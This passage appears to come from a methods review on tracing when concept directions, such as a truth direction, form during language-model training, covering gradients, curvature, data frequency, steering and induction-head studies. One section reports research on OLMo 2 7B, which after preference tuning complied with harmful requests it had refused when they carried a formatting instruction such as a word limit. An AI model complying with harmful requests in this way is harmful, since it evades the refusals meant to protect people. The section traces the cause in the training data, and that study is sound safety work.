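If the alignment is stronger than it is with shuffled labels, the spread of the activations alone doesn't explain it. But a familiarity direction might exceed the shuffled labels by just as much, so she still needs to compare the truth and familiarity directions, as her decision rule specified, before attributing the alignment to truth.

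### Loss

The training loss is the easiest quantity to obtain and the least informative. It falls throughout a normal run, so it correlates with nearly everything that grows. It also averages over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with truth. In the mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues propose, recognising a false statement reduces the loss on the next fact by at most 0.08 bits when 1% of the sequences are false. If such facts made up one token in a hundred, the average loss would fall by at most 0.0008 bits when the direction formed, which is too little to see on a plot.

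A researcher should therefore measure the loss that the mechanism should change, which here is the loss on a second fact, measured separately after a true first fact and after a false one. When the direction forms, the model should become more confident about the second fact after a true statement and less confident after a false one. The loss on the first fact should stay the same, and it serves as a control because general improvement would lower the loss on both facts.

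Loss also helps line up runs that learn at different speeds. If the direction appears at step 15,000 in one run and step 25,000 in another, but at the same loss in both, its timing depends more on general progress than on the number of updates.

### Gradients with respect to activations

At the last layer, the target is the difference between two readout vectors from the earlier derivation. At other layers, it is the difference between the average gradients on true and false statements. The researcher also has to specify which truth direction she is comparing with the target. Across three model families, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best direction for reading a concept was not the best one for steering the model.

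Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared probes with gradients at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They trained probes for 12 concepts, such as part of speech, named entities and word frequency. Instead of averaging the gradients, they measured what share of the gradients' squared length lay in the space spanned by the probe's directions:

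π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².

Here g is the gradient of the next-token loss at one activation, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's space. A random space of k dimensions out of d would receive a share of k/d on average, so they computed

log₂(π / (k/d)),

which is 0 at the random level and rises by 1 each time the share doubles. For a one-dimensional probe in 2,048 dimensions, the random share is 0.05%, and a share of 0.2% scores about 2.

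A probe can do well by memorising a label for each word, so they repeated the calculation with control probes trained on a random label for each type of word. They subtracted the control score from the real score and called the difference Concept Energy. It was positive in 59% of their measurements over the first 32 steps, and in 90% from step 64 onward. Its first clear peak came before the interval in which the probe improved fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410M model and for 9 of the 12 in the 1B model. Some concepts had further peaks after the probe's score had levelled off.

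This is good evidence that the loss is unusually sensitive along the directions that probes find, but weaker evidence that the gradient creates those directions, partly because squaring removes the sign. If half the examples push activations one way along v and half push them back, v receives a large share of the squared gradients even though the average push is zero. The timing also depends on how they defined the two events, especially on the rule for discarding spurious peaks, because the first peak of a noisy curve tends to come early by chance. The random baseline treats all dimensions alike, but subtracting the control partly corrects for this because the control probes were trained on the same activations. They studied a single training run for each model size, so the three seeds they used for the probes don't show how much the order would vary between runs.

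Few other studies compare a concept's direction with the loss gradient. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested alignment at seven checkpoints, and their results were inconclusive. No one seems to have published a test that refuted an alignment prediction with enough data to do so, although researchers may have run such tests.

In a small enough network, mathematics can replace the test. Ravfogel and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of their model, that three large gradient steps are enough to build the matrix that produces a truth direction. When the model reads a subject and an attribute, this matrix adds four terms to the residual stream. It subtracts the subject it read and adds the subject that the attribute really belongs to. It also adds the attribute it expected and subtracts the one it read. If the statement is true, the terms within each pair cancel, at least partly. If the statement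 is false, they don't, and the total is longer. Its squared length is greater by

2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂,

where α₁ and α₂ are the sizes of the two subject terms and β₁ and β₂ those of the attribute terms. Normalisation then divides by the length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can read.

If the mechanism in the proof also operates in a real model, activation vectors should be longer on false statements than on true ones before normalisation, and this gap should be present by the time the truth direction appears. If the direction appeared without the gap, that would be evidence against this mechanism.

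### From weight updates to activations

A weight update and a truth direction v have different dimensions, so cosine similarity can't compare them directly. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the update is a matrix of 16.8 million numbers, while v has 2,048. To compare them, the researcher first has to work out how the update changes the activations.

The simplest way is to run the same statements through both checkpoints and subtract:

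Δh_i = h_i(t₂) − h_i(t₁).

This includes the effects of every layer. For a single small update Δθ, she can use the approximation

Δh_i ≈ J_i Δθ,

where J_i holds the derivatives of the activation with respect to every weight. Standard software can compute the product without storing J_i, which would be enormous. She can also set Δθ to zero everywhere except in one layer, to see how much that layer contributed. For large changes the approximation fails, and she should copy one layer's new weights into the old checkpoint and run it, much as Dahiya and Blondin did with a single attention head.

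Averaging Δh over true statements and subtracting its average over false ones gives the change in the truth direction, Δv = v(t₂) − v(t₁). Comparing Δv with v at either checkpoint is biased, because Δv is computed from both. If v is pure noise at both checkpoints, with equal lengths and unrelated directions, Δv still has a cosine of +0.71 with v(t₂) and −0.71 with v(t₁). A researcher might conclude from the first cosine that training is building the direction, or from the second that training is destroying it. She can avoid this by computing v(t₁) from one half of her statements and Δv from the other half, so that the same errors don't appear in both. If v(t₁) comes from noise alone, the expected cosine is then about zero.

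Testing the mechanism means comparing Δv with the push that the gradients predict, and the spacing of checkpoints is again a problem. A gradient computed at step 20,000 describes the next update, but the next Pythia checkpoint comes a thousand updates later, and the weights may not keep moving the same way for that long. Wang, Tang and Qi tested whether each weight in Pythia models moved in the same direction over the next five checkpoints as it had over the last one. In the large weight matrices, past movement predicted later movement poorly overall, although small groups of weights were more predictable for a time. At some stages in the 70M model, the weights in these matrices kept their direction less often than chance. Adam also rescales the updates, which adds to the mismatch between Δv and the predicted push.

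If Δv doesn't match the gradient at one checkpoint, the mechanism may still be right. A fairer test would be to save the model every few steps, or to resume the run and add up the predicted changes along the way.

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an early experiment that trained small language models on Wikipedia text and recorded every weight update except those to the token embeddings and the readout. The record took up 882 gigabytes for 12.2 million parameters. Updates from whole batches of 20 texts were too noisy to reveal anything, so the experiment computed a separate update for each text to find unusually large changes. One neuron changed sharply when the text contained "war". Among the cases where the model predicted "war" with the neuron on, off, or both, switching the neuron off changed whether the model predicted that word 56% of the time.

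However, the neuron was not specific to "war". Predictions of "film" flipped just as often, though the updates had not linked this neuron to that word. The method mostly failed in the early layers, where switching a neuron off changed the predictions of hundreds of words and the updates had linked the neuron to almost none of them. The method also works on single neurons, so applying it to a direction would require projecting every recorded update as described above.

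### Curvature

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most sharply.

Researchers usually compute the Hessian with respect to the weights, which gives one number per checkpoint to set beside the truth direction's onset. They can also compute it with respect to the activations and ask whether the loss bends more along v than along other directions. For the two-way question at the last layer, the second derivative of the loss from the earlier derivation is

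H = σ(s)σ(−s)(w_a − w_b)(w_a − w_b)ᵀ,

so the loss bends only along w_a − w_b. That is the same direction in which the gradient points. A researcher who finds that v aligns with both the gradient and the curvature at the last layer has one piece of evidence, and shouldn't present it as two.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested whether changes in geometry precede new abilities. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. A model counted as having acquired a task at the first of three checkpoints in a row with at least 50% accuracy. The main measure was RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

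RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

The p_i are the singular values of the activation matrix, divided by their sum. If the activations were spread equally across ten dimensions, RankMe would be 10.

On every task, RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. In the smallest model, Billa also measured curvature and gradients and counted how often each measure changed before the model learned one of the harder tasks.

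| Measure | Changed before acquisition | Billa's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | Clear |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 8 of 8 | Too noisy to rely on |
| Diversity of gradients between batches | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Diversity of gradients between examples | 3 of 8 | Usually too late |
| Local learning coefficient, which estimates the complexity of the loss near the current weights | No distinct event | Peaks early, then declines |

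For modular arithmetic, the largest eigenvalue moved between 200 and 1,600 within the first 2,000 steps. A curve that varies this much will have some peak or dip before almost any later event.

The perfect score for RankMe is also weaker evidence than it seems. RankMe falls in the first thousand steps on every task, and the harder tasks mostly take thousands of steps to learn, so any change at the start of training would come before them. A real precursor of a particular ability should also predict which of the harder tasks a model learns first, and RankMe did not. Whether RankMe fell first also depended on the definition of acquisition. When Billa used the halfway point of the log-probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, RankMe came first in only 22% of cases at 85 million parameters, though accuracy was still close to zero at that halfway point.

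Billa then measured RankMe in Pythia models of 160M, 410M and 2.8B parameters, using the deduplicated versions, which don't have the fault in the standard 2.8B files. On seven standard benchmarks, RankMe did not fall before the models gained the ability. Billa expected this, because the tasks are easy for models of this size. On a harder test of logical deduction, the 2.8B model answered nothing correctly until after step 10,000 and reached 24% at step 50,000, long after RankMe reached its minimum at step 32. This result comes from one task in one run, and step 32 is again so early that it precedes nearly everything the model learns.

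Billa tested whether the early reorganisation matters by freezing one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps. In one run, the model learned the hardest additions 14,000 steps later when the output layer was frozen and 8,000 steps earlier when the input layer was frozen. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed addition. Billa says the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence. Even without freezing, the model learned these additions at step 19,500 in one set of results and at step 7,500 in another, so the differences between runs are about as large as the effect.

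These measures can support a prediction about order, but none of them involves a probe direction, so the same fall in RankMe would be consistent with a truth direction pointing anywhere.

### Concept frequency

Testing whether a direction follows the data requires knowing which data the model had been trained on by each checkpoint. For *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about two trillion tokens of training batches from two OLMo models for about 10,000 names and terms. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred in the same training sequence. The search took 900 processors about a day.

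They compared the counts with linear approximations of factual relations. For a relation such as a country's capital, they took the model's activation s at the subject in a middle layer and its activation o just before the answer, and fitted

o ≈ Ws + b

from eight examples. To see whether the approximation described the model's own computation, they used it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that succeed is the relation's causality score.

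Causality correlated with how often subject and object occurred together (r = 0.82), and less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred overall. Once the facts in a relation had occurred an average of about 1,000 times each, OLMo-7B nearly always had a causality score above 0.9. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and about 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

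Counts and causality both rise during training, so a correlation between them across eight checkpoints could come from that shared trend alone. Comparing relations at a fixed checkpoint gives better evidence, because a trend over time can't explain differences between them. At the earliest checkpoint examined, after 41 billion tokens, the relations already above the threshold had high causality scores and many of the others didn't.

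Something other than frequency might explain the linear structure. Frequent relations may be simpler or have fewer possible answers, and only about two dozen relations were tested. Accurate recall also didn't always come with linear structure. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%.

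Merullo and colleagues also tested the reverse prediction by fitting a formula to one model and using it to estimate how often terms occurred in another model's training data. When they fitted the formula to OLMo and estimated how often answers such as "trumpet" occurred in GPT-J's data, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The figure was 42% when the formula used only the model's confidence and accuracy, and 31% when every estimate was the average. From GPT-J to OLMo, it was 49%, against 41% for both alternatives. The linear measures were barely better than the average at estimating how often subject and answer occurred together in OLMo's data. Because the linear measures improved the estimates much less for OLMo than for GPT-J, the relationship may depend on details of the models or their data.

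The researcher can apply this design to the truth direction by comparing topics at step 20,000, as in the earlier example. This wouldn't test the specific mechanism Ravfogel and colleagues propose, because that mechanism depends on how often falsehoods occur near one another.

They checked whether falsehoods cluster in real text, using news articles in which annotators had marked every event as certain, uncertain or denied. Excluding the uncertain events, about 2.1% were denied, and these counted as false. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected if false events were scattered at random. This clustering only loosely supports the mechanism's starting assumption, because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as "false", whereas the mechanism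 requires clustering among statements that are themselves wrong.

### Changing the data

Merullo and colleagues used existing training data without changing it, so all their results are correlational. A researcher who chooses the training data can rule out most of the alternative explanations.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a direction follows the order of training in *Fresh in memory*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another, replacing the names with random strings so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. For each set, they averaged the model's activations on new questions. The six averages lay in the order of training along one direction. A probe distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the probe's training data.

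All six averages come from the same finished model, so a trend across checkpoints cannot produce the result. The probe's accuracy fell to 50% when all the sets were mixed together from the start, when the model had not been fine-tuned, or when the probe's labels were shuffled. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also matched the first and second sets of a two-stage model on six statistics of the activations, such as their length, and separately on seven measures of confidence. At eight of the last ten token positions, matching lowered accuracy no more than randomly discarding the same amount of data.

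Training on one of the six sets a second time moved its average to the "most recent" end of the direction, so the direction does not follow the time of first exposure. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of 5 moved its average the same way, so the direction also reflects the amount of training. Recency isn't the full explanation either, because the probe still distinguished the first set from the last with 63% accuracy after 30 further passes over all the data mixed together, when every set was equally recent. None of this was visible in the original six stages alone, where the averages matched the training order perfectly.

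Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to eight billion parameters on artificial data. The direction was nearly the same in four runs with different data, which led them to suspect that it existed before fine-tuning. If so, their experiment shows how fine-tuning places new facts along the direction, but not how the direction formed.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used a direction to find the data responsible for a fault in OLMo 2 7B. The fault appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage of fine-tuning in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one accepted and one rejected. After DPO, the model complied with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

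Goodfire collected 150 prompts on which this happened. It ran the old refusals and the new answers through the pre-DPO model and averaged the difference between their activations. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, it then computed a similar difference by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's, and ranked the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the first vector. The highest-ranked pairs, with cosines of up to 0.59, mostly contained harmful requests that the accepted response had complied with.

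A high cosine similarity alone would not have shown whether those pairs caused the behaviour, so Goodfire changed the data, repeated the DPO training, and measured harmful responses on 120 new prompts.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "accepted" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all responses from the four worst of the 20 models that had written them | 84% |

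As a control, Goodfire removed the same number of pairs at random. It also ranked the pairs with a gradient-based method and with a language model that judged how toxic each response was. With 30,000 pairs removed, ranking by the direction gave the largest reduction, at about a tenth of the cost. With the smallest number removed, both alternatives gave larger reductions.

The retraining is strong evidence that these pairs caused much of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model learned it through this direction. A direction that only detects harmful compliance would pick out the same pairs, and selecting pairs by toxicity rating, which uses no activations, also reduced the behaviour. Swapping the labels also differs from removing the pairs, because it trains the model to refuse as well as taking away the examples of compliance.

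Goodfire built its method on *Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic. *Persona Vectors* uses directions for a model's character traits to identify the training data associated with those traits. Before training, a researcher can rank several datasets by how far their responses lie along such a direction and write down which should shift the model most. She then fine-tunes on each dataset to test the prediction.

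For the truth direction, she could resume a run from one checkpoint with three versions of the data: the original, one with extra false statements placed near each other, and one with the same false statements scattered through the text. If clustering matters, the direction should be stronger in the clustered version than in the scattered one at the same later step. If those two match but both differ from the original, the amount of false text matters but its arrangement doesn't. The more the direction varies between seeds, the more times she has to repeat each version.

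## Testing whether the model uses the direction, and from when

A truth direction may appear at the predicted step and follow the training data closely, and the model may still not use it. To find out, the researcher asks three questions at every checkpoint:

- Readability: can a probe tell true statements from false ones?
- Expression: do the model's own answers tell them apart?
- Use: does changing the activations along the direction change the answers?

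The probe's accuracy, the model's answers and the effect of changing the direction can shift at different times in training. At step 5,000, a probe might already separate true statements from false ones while the model answers "true" to all of them. By step 20,000, the model might answer correctly but use some other direction, so changing the one the probe found has no effect.

She measures readability with the probe's AUROC, as before. She measures expression without a probe, by computing the AUROC of the model's margin s between "true" and "false", which shows how well the margin ranks true statements above false ones. She needs to intervene only to test whether the model uses the direction.

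### Steering and projection

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + λv̂,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and λ is the strength. Projecting the direction out removes the differences between statements along it:

h ← h − (v̂·h − m)v̂,

where m is the average of v̂·h over all the statements. Setting m to zero is simpler, but it can give the activations values that never occur naturally.

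If steering along v changes the answers, the model is sensitive to that direction, but it may not normally rely on it, because a large enough push can disturb almost any computation. If projecting out v changes the answers more than projecting out comparable directions does, the model at that checkpoint depends on the variation along v. If the answers don't change, the model may still use v, because other directions may carry the same information or later layers may restore what the projection removed.

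A strength that is large for the activations of an early checkpoint may be negligible later, when activations have grown. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) rescales the strength for each layer to make layers comparable, and checkpoints need the same treatment. A natural choice is to add the whole of v, which moves the average false statement to where the average true one lies. She can then report

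share = (average change in s from adding v to false statements) / (average s on true statements − average s on false ones).

If the margin is normally 2.0 higher on true statements than on false ones, and adding v raises it by 1.5, the share is 75%. If she adds v after the final normalisation, the share is always 100%, because v·(w_a − w_b) equals the difference in average margins, so she has to add it at an earlier layer. At checkpoints where the margin does not yet differ between true and false statements, the denominator is close to zero, so she should report the increase and the normal difference as well as their ratio.

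The choice of estimator matters more here than it did for reading. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the class means differed along (1, 0), while logistic regression gave (1, −0.9), which is (0.74, −0.67) when scaled to length 1. Suppose the model's margin is the sum of the two coordinates. Steering by one unit raises the margin by 1 along the class-mean direction but by only 0.07 along the logistic-regression direction. Projecting out the logistic-regression direction also leaves a gap of 0.67 between class means that were originally 1 apart. A researcher who used that direction for both tests might conclude that the model ignores truth, when the fault was in her choice of direction.

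She needs two comparisons. Pushing along directions computed from shuffled labels, scaled to the same length, shows what an arbitrary push does. A small push raises the margin fastest along the gradient of s with respect to h, so if even that push has no measurable effect, the test is too weak to find anything. She should also track the loss on ordinary text, since steering one behaviour can change many others.

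*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a successful steering test in a finished model. DPO had raised the rate at which the model answered from the text in its prompt from 46.7% to 75.9% on 137 questions. Steering the original model along a direction that DPO had amplified raised the rate to 58.4%, which is 40% of the gain. At one strength, steering corrected 11.7% of answers and made 1.5% wrong, while random directions corrected 1.5% and made 2.9% wrong.

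A direction can also lose its effect as training continues. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested a refusal vector at a range of strengths and found S-shaped responses, which were flat at low strengths, steep at intermediate ones, and flat again at high ones. The vector had less effect on models that had been trained while being steered with it, and recomputing it from the newly trained model restored only part of the lost effect. If an old direction stops working at a later checkpoint, the researcher should recompute it before concluding that the model no longer uses it.

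### Readable at step 1,000 but not steerable

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun investigated all three questions in six Pythia models, from 160M to 12B parameters, at eight checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The four families of tasks contrast answer formats, add distracting cues, set the right answer against a learned prior, and test for interference from related but wrong patterns. There are 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family. Xun used an intact release of the 2.8B model.

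The measures share an answer score,

s(x) = z_right(x) − max z_other(x),

which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any other token.

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | AUROC of a logistic-regression probe | At least 0.990 for every size from step 1,000 |
| Expression | AUROC of s(x) against the correct label | Gradual growth, for example from 0.52 to 0.91 in the 12B model |
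| Use | z = (e − μ_null)/σ_null | Between −2 and 2 in 43 of 48 cells |

In the last row, e is the average change in s after adding a vector of length λ along the probe direction. Random directions of the same length, added at the same layer, supply the mean μ_null and standard deviation σ_null. A cell is one model at one checkpoint. These are the z-scores for all 48, with the five outside the range in bold:

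| Step | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −0.83 | −1.81 | **−2.68** | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −0.13 | **−2.65** | −0.57 | **−2.48** | −0.55 | **−2.43** |
| 4,000 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | −0.95 | 0.25 | 1.21 | −0.91 | 0.80 | **2.49** |
| 16,000 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 1.38 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
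| 64,000 | −0.16 | −0.79 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | −0.60 | 1.22 | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.45 | −0.56 |

Xun concludes that a probe can read a property long before anyone can steer the model along the same direction, and that this gap persists in larger models. Because a probe may detect a property well but be useless for steering, people writing a safety case shouldn't infer control from probe accuracy.

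The pre-registered hypotheses instead assumed a single onset that would shift with model size or consolidate steadily during training. For size, the slope of onset against the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87. For training time, three of the six models had slopes reliably below zero, one of them by only 5.8 × 10⁻¹², and three were undecided, so there was no majority. Xun reports both hypotheses as "INDETERMINATE", as the plan required. The account of three separate timings explains after the fact why they failed, so it still needs its own test. One positive pre-registered result was that the effect of learned priors on the answers grew with model size, though the interval, from 0.0006 to 0.291, barely excludes zero.

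Xun then repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo 2 and scored the repeat "weak", the highest score the plan allowed for fewer than three sizes. Xun reports the same ordering with smaller magnitudes but gives no figures.

### How far the null results go

The readability result is an example of the saturation described earlier, and the wording of the prompts may explain it. Xun tests checkpoints from step 1,000 onward and does not report a control experiment with an untrained network.

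Saturation also determines the order in advance, because nothing can come before readability if readability is at its ceiling at the first checkpoint. Xun reports that readability came first in 11 of 11 "pattern-1" units, but defines these as units whose milestones occur in the expected order. The units may therefore have been selected for the order that the count is supposed to demonstrate.

Comparing onsets is also misleading when one measure is more sensitive than the other. Suppose readability and steering effects both grow linearly over 100,000 steps. If the researcher can detect readability at 5% of its final size but steering effects only at 50%, she will record onsets at steps 5,000 and 50,000, even though the two developed together.

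Xun's claim that expression develops later in larger models doesn't fit the figures for the four models with complete series. The 6.9B model was ahead of the 2.8B model from step 16,000 to step 64,000, and the 1B model was behind all three larger ones from step 8,000 onward.

Five of the 48 z-scores fall outside the range, which isn't remarkable. If the cells were independent and there were no real effects, about 2.2 would fall outside by chance, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time. All twelve values at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, which would have a 1 in 4,096 chance if each sign were an independent coin toss. The cells share prompts and neighbouring checkpoints, so the true probability is higher, but steering early in training probably did some harm. From step 4,000 onward, the 36 values average +0.27, which is consistent with a weak effect in the intended direction.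 Xun also points out the cluster of early negative values, and draws no conclusion from the single positive result at 12B.

The noise floor, which Xun defines as the median size of the effects of random directions, limits what the study can rule out in the largest models. It rises from 0.004 at 160M to 0.012 at 2.8B, 0.029 at 6.9B and 0.033 at 12B. The largest effect in any cell was 0.016. Xun says this is at or below the floor for the three largest models, but it is above the floor at 2.8B. At 6.9B and 12B, every effect is unresolved under the paper's rule, which is a weaker finding than no effect.

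The figures are also hard to reconcile. If random effects are roughly normal around zero, their standard deviation is about 1.5 times the floor, or 0.049 at 12B. A z-score of 2.49 would then require an effect of about 0.12, more than seven times the largest one reported. The mismatch may come from how the paper combines the four task families into one z-score, which it doesn't explain.

Xun argues that the push wasn't too weak, because the effect in the null cells stayed flat at every strength tested. But the paper doesn't list those strengths, and they could all have been too weak, since an S-shaped response is flat at its weak end. The main results use λ = 1, but the relative size of that push changed during training. In the 12B model, the typical size C of the activations' component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end. Adding 1 was therefore 26 times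 the typical component at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end, which may help explain why the harmful effects came early.

The proposed mechanism also depends on C. Xun divides the effect of a unit push by C and finds that the ratio is at most about 0.11% at the last checkpoint of the three largest models. Xun infers that the output depends less and less on the direction. But the ratio falls whenever C grows, even if the output is as sensitive to the direction as before. Multiplying the effect by C would instead estimate the effect of a push of typical size. For the finished 12B model, that estimate is about 0.005, still well below the noise floor.

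Xun argues that a single addition along the probe's direction is the most direct test of whether a direction that works for reading a property also works for steering, and that editing weights or training a more elaborate intervention would answer other questions. This is reasonable. The null results are fair evidence against assuming that any accurate probe can steer a model, but they are poor evidence that the models didn't use the properties, because the study steered along logistic-regression weights, which can miss what a model uses. The study is also a single-author preprint with one training run per model size, and Xun has promised the code but not yet released it.

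### Large effects at the same checkpoints

Early Pythia checkpoints do respond strongly to some interventions. In the task with repeated names, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activation at the second mention of the name in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model. This raised the average margin for the correct name by 0.95 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.12 in the finished model. The effect also reversed in the 6.9B model (+0.84, then −4.12) and the 12B model (+0.43, then −3.96).

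These results don't show that the early model used a particular direction. In the 160M model, random vectors of the same length as the original activation worked almost as well as activations from a matched prompt, changing the margin by +0.92 and −4.13, so disrupting whatever the model had stored at that position was enough to produce the effect. Replacing a whole activation is also a far larger edit than adding a vector of length 1. Still, the reversal means a researcher can't infer a component's early role from its final one.

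It also affects how she should summarise causal effects over time. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked features involved in subject–verb agreement with a crosscoder, a network that finds one shared set of features in several checkpoints. For each feature they estimated the effect IE of removing it on the model's preference for the correct word, and then computed

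RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

for each of three checkpoints c. In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns such as "students" had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered most at the middle checkpoint. The measure is useful for dating a feature's importance. But it discards the sign, so applied to Dahiya and Blondin's two effects it would give shares of 0.19 and 0.81, and harm would look like an early form of help. It also discards the size, since a feature with a negligible effect everywhere can have a share near 1. The signed effects should appear beside the shares.

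### Changing when syntactic structure forms

All these interventions provide evidence only about the checkpoint that the researcher edits. As Barez and colleagues point out for induction heads, editing a checkpoint doesn't show that a structure's formation caused an ability to develop, so researchers have to change the training to test that.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) did this for syntactic attention structure in BERT, which fills in masked words. Some of BERT's heads attend mainly to grammatically related words, for example from "nests" to "builds" and "ugly" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests. To measure this structure, they found the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often its strongest attention identified the word that another word depends on. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence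 pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes a pair if it scores the correct sentence higher, so chance is 50%.

In ordinary training, syntactic attention rose abruptly and grammatical ability began to improve soon afterwards, both during a steep fall in the loss between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. To test whether the second change depended on the first, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

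loss = masked-word loss + λ Σ γ(i, j).

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the strongest attention from one word to the other in any head, added over both directions. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. The results are averages over three seeds at step 100,000.

| Syntactic attention | Masked-word loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
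| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppression lowered grammatical accuracy from 74% to 67% and removed the sudden improvement. Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong a claim for a drop of seven percentage points. They accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost.

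The penalty might have damaged the model generally rather than its grammar in particular. The runs that promoted syntactic attention are evidence against this, because their loss was even worse but their BLiMP accuracy didn't fall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could have acted on something closely related to syntactic attention, but they note that when they shifted the onset of syntactic attention, grammatical ability still improved only after the new onset. Penalising attention between the same number of unrelated words would be a useful further control.

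The effect of suppression depended on its timing. Chen and colleagues found that suppression for 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, but they chose that duration because it gave the best test loss, and the advantage faded with longer training. Ending suppression near step 6,000, while the model was abruptly learning an alternative strategy, produced the worst models. After longer suppression, the jump in syntactic attention never occurred. Ranadive and colleagues found the reverse pattern for selective neurons, where a penalty did harm only if it covered the start of training. A researcher who tests a single window could conclude that an intervention helps or harms, depending on the window, so she should choose several in advance.

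Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammatical accuracy across the 25 MultiBERTs seeds. This needn't contradict the intervention result. If every seed develops enough syntactic attention, the remaining differences may not affect accuracy, and only an intervention can reduce syntactic attention below the level required.

### Suppressing induction heads during training

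Comparable work since then has mostly concerned induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to testing Yin and Steinhardt's stepping-stone idea. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with Pythia's configuration and left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the text. The excluded tokens, 31.7% of the total, are the ones an induction head can predict, so training rewarded copying much less.

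After 19,900 steps, the model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. Only one head had a strong induction pattern at any point in training, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. The model still learned to do few-shot tasks whose answers it couldn't copy, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other examples. Its accuracy averaged 19.5% over 34 tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues excluded the right answer from the examples, its accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. Both models learned to do these tasks at about the same time.

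To check whether the choice of tokens mattered, they trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. At step 5,000, this model scored 93.5% on repeated sequences, almost the same as the normally trained model (93.7%), while the model with targeted exclusion scored 13.3%. This controls well for the amount of training signal, but it covers only the first 5,000 steps.

The experiment is strong evidence that few-shot ability doesn't require the usual burst of induction heads, though the weak copying that remained may still have contributed. Accuracy was low in both models, and the main comparison uses one seed. Two supplementary runs on different hardware and at a different numerical precision showed similar trends.

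Changing the weight given to particular training examples is a gentler intervention. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from an estimate of how small changes in the data alter measures of a network's structure:

dμ = χ dh.

Here dh is the change in the data, dμ is the resulting change in the structure, and the matrix χ measures how strongly each part of the structure responds to each kind of data. Inverting the relation gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the structure. In a model with three million parameters, giving more weight to the tokens this method identified made the induction circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented its formation. A researcher could use the same method to write down a dose prediction before training.

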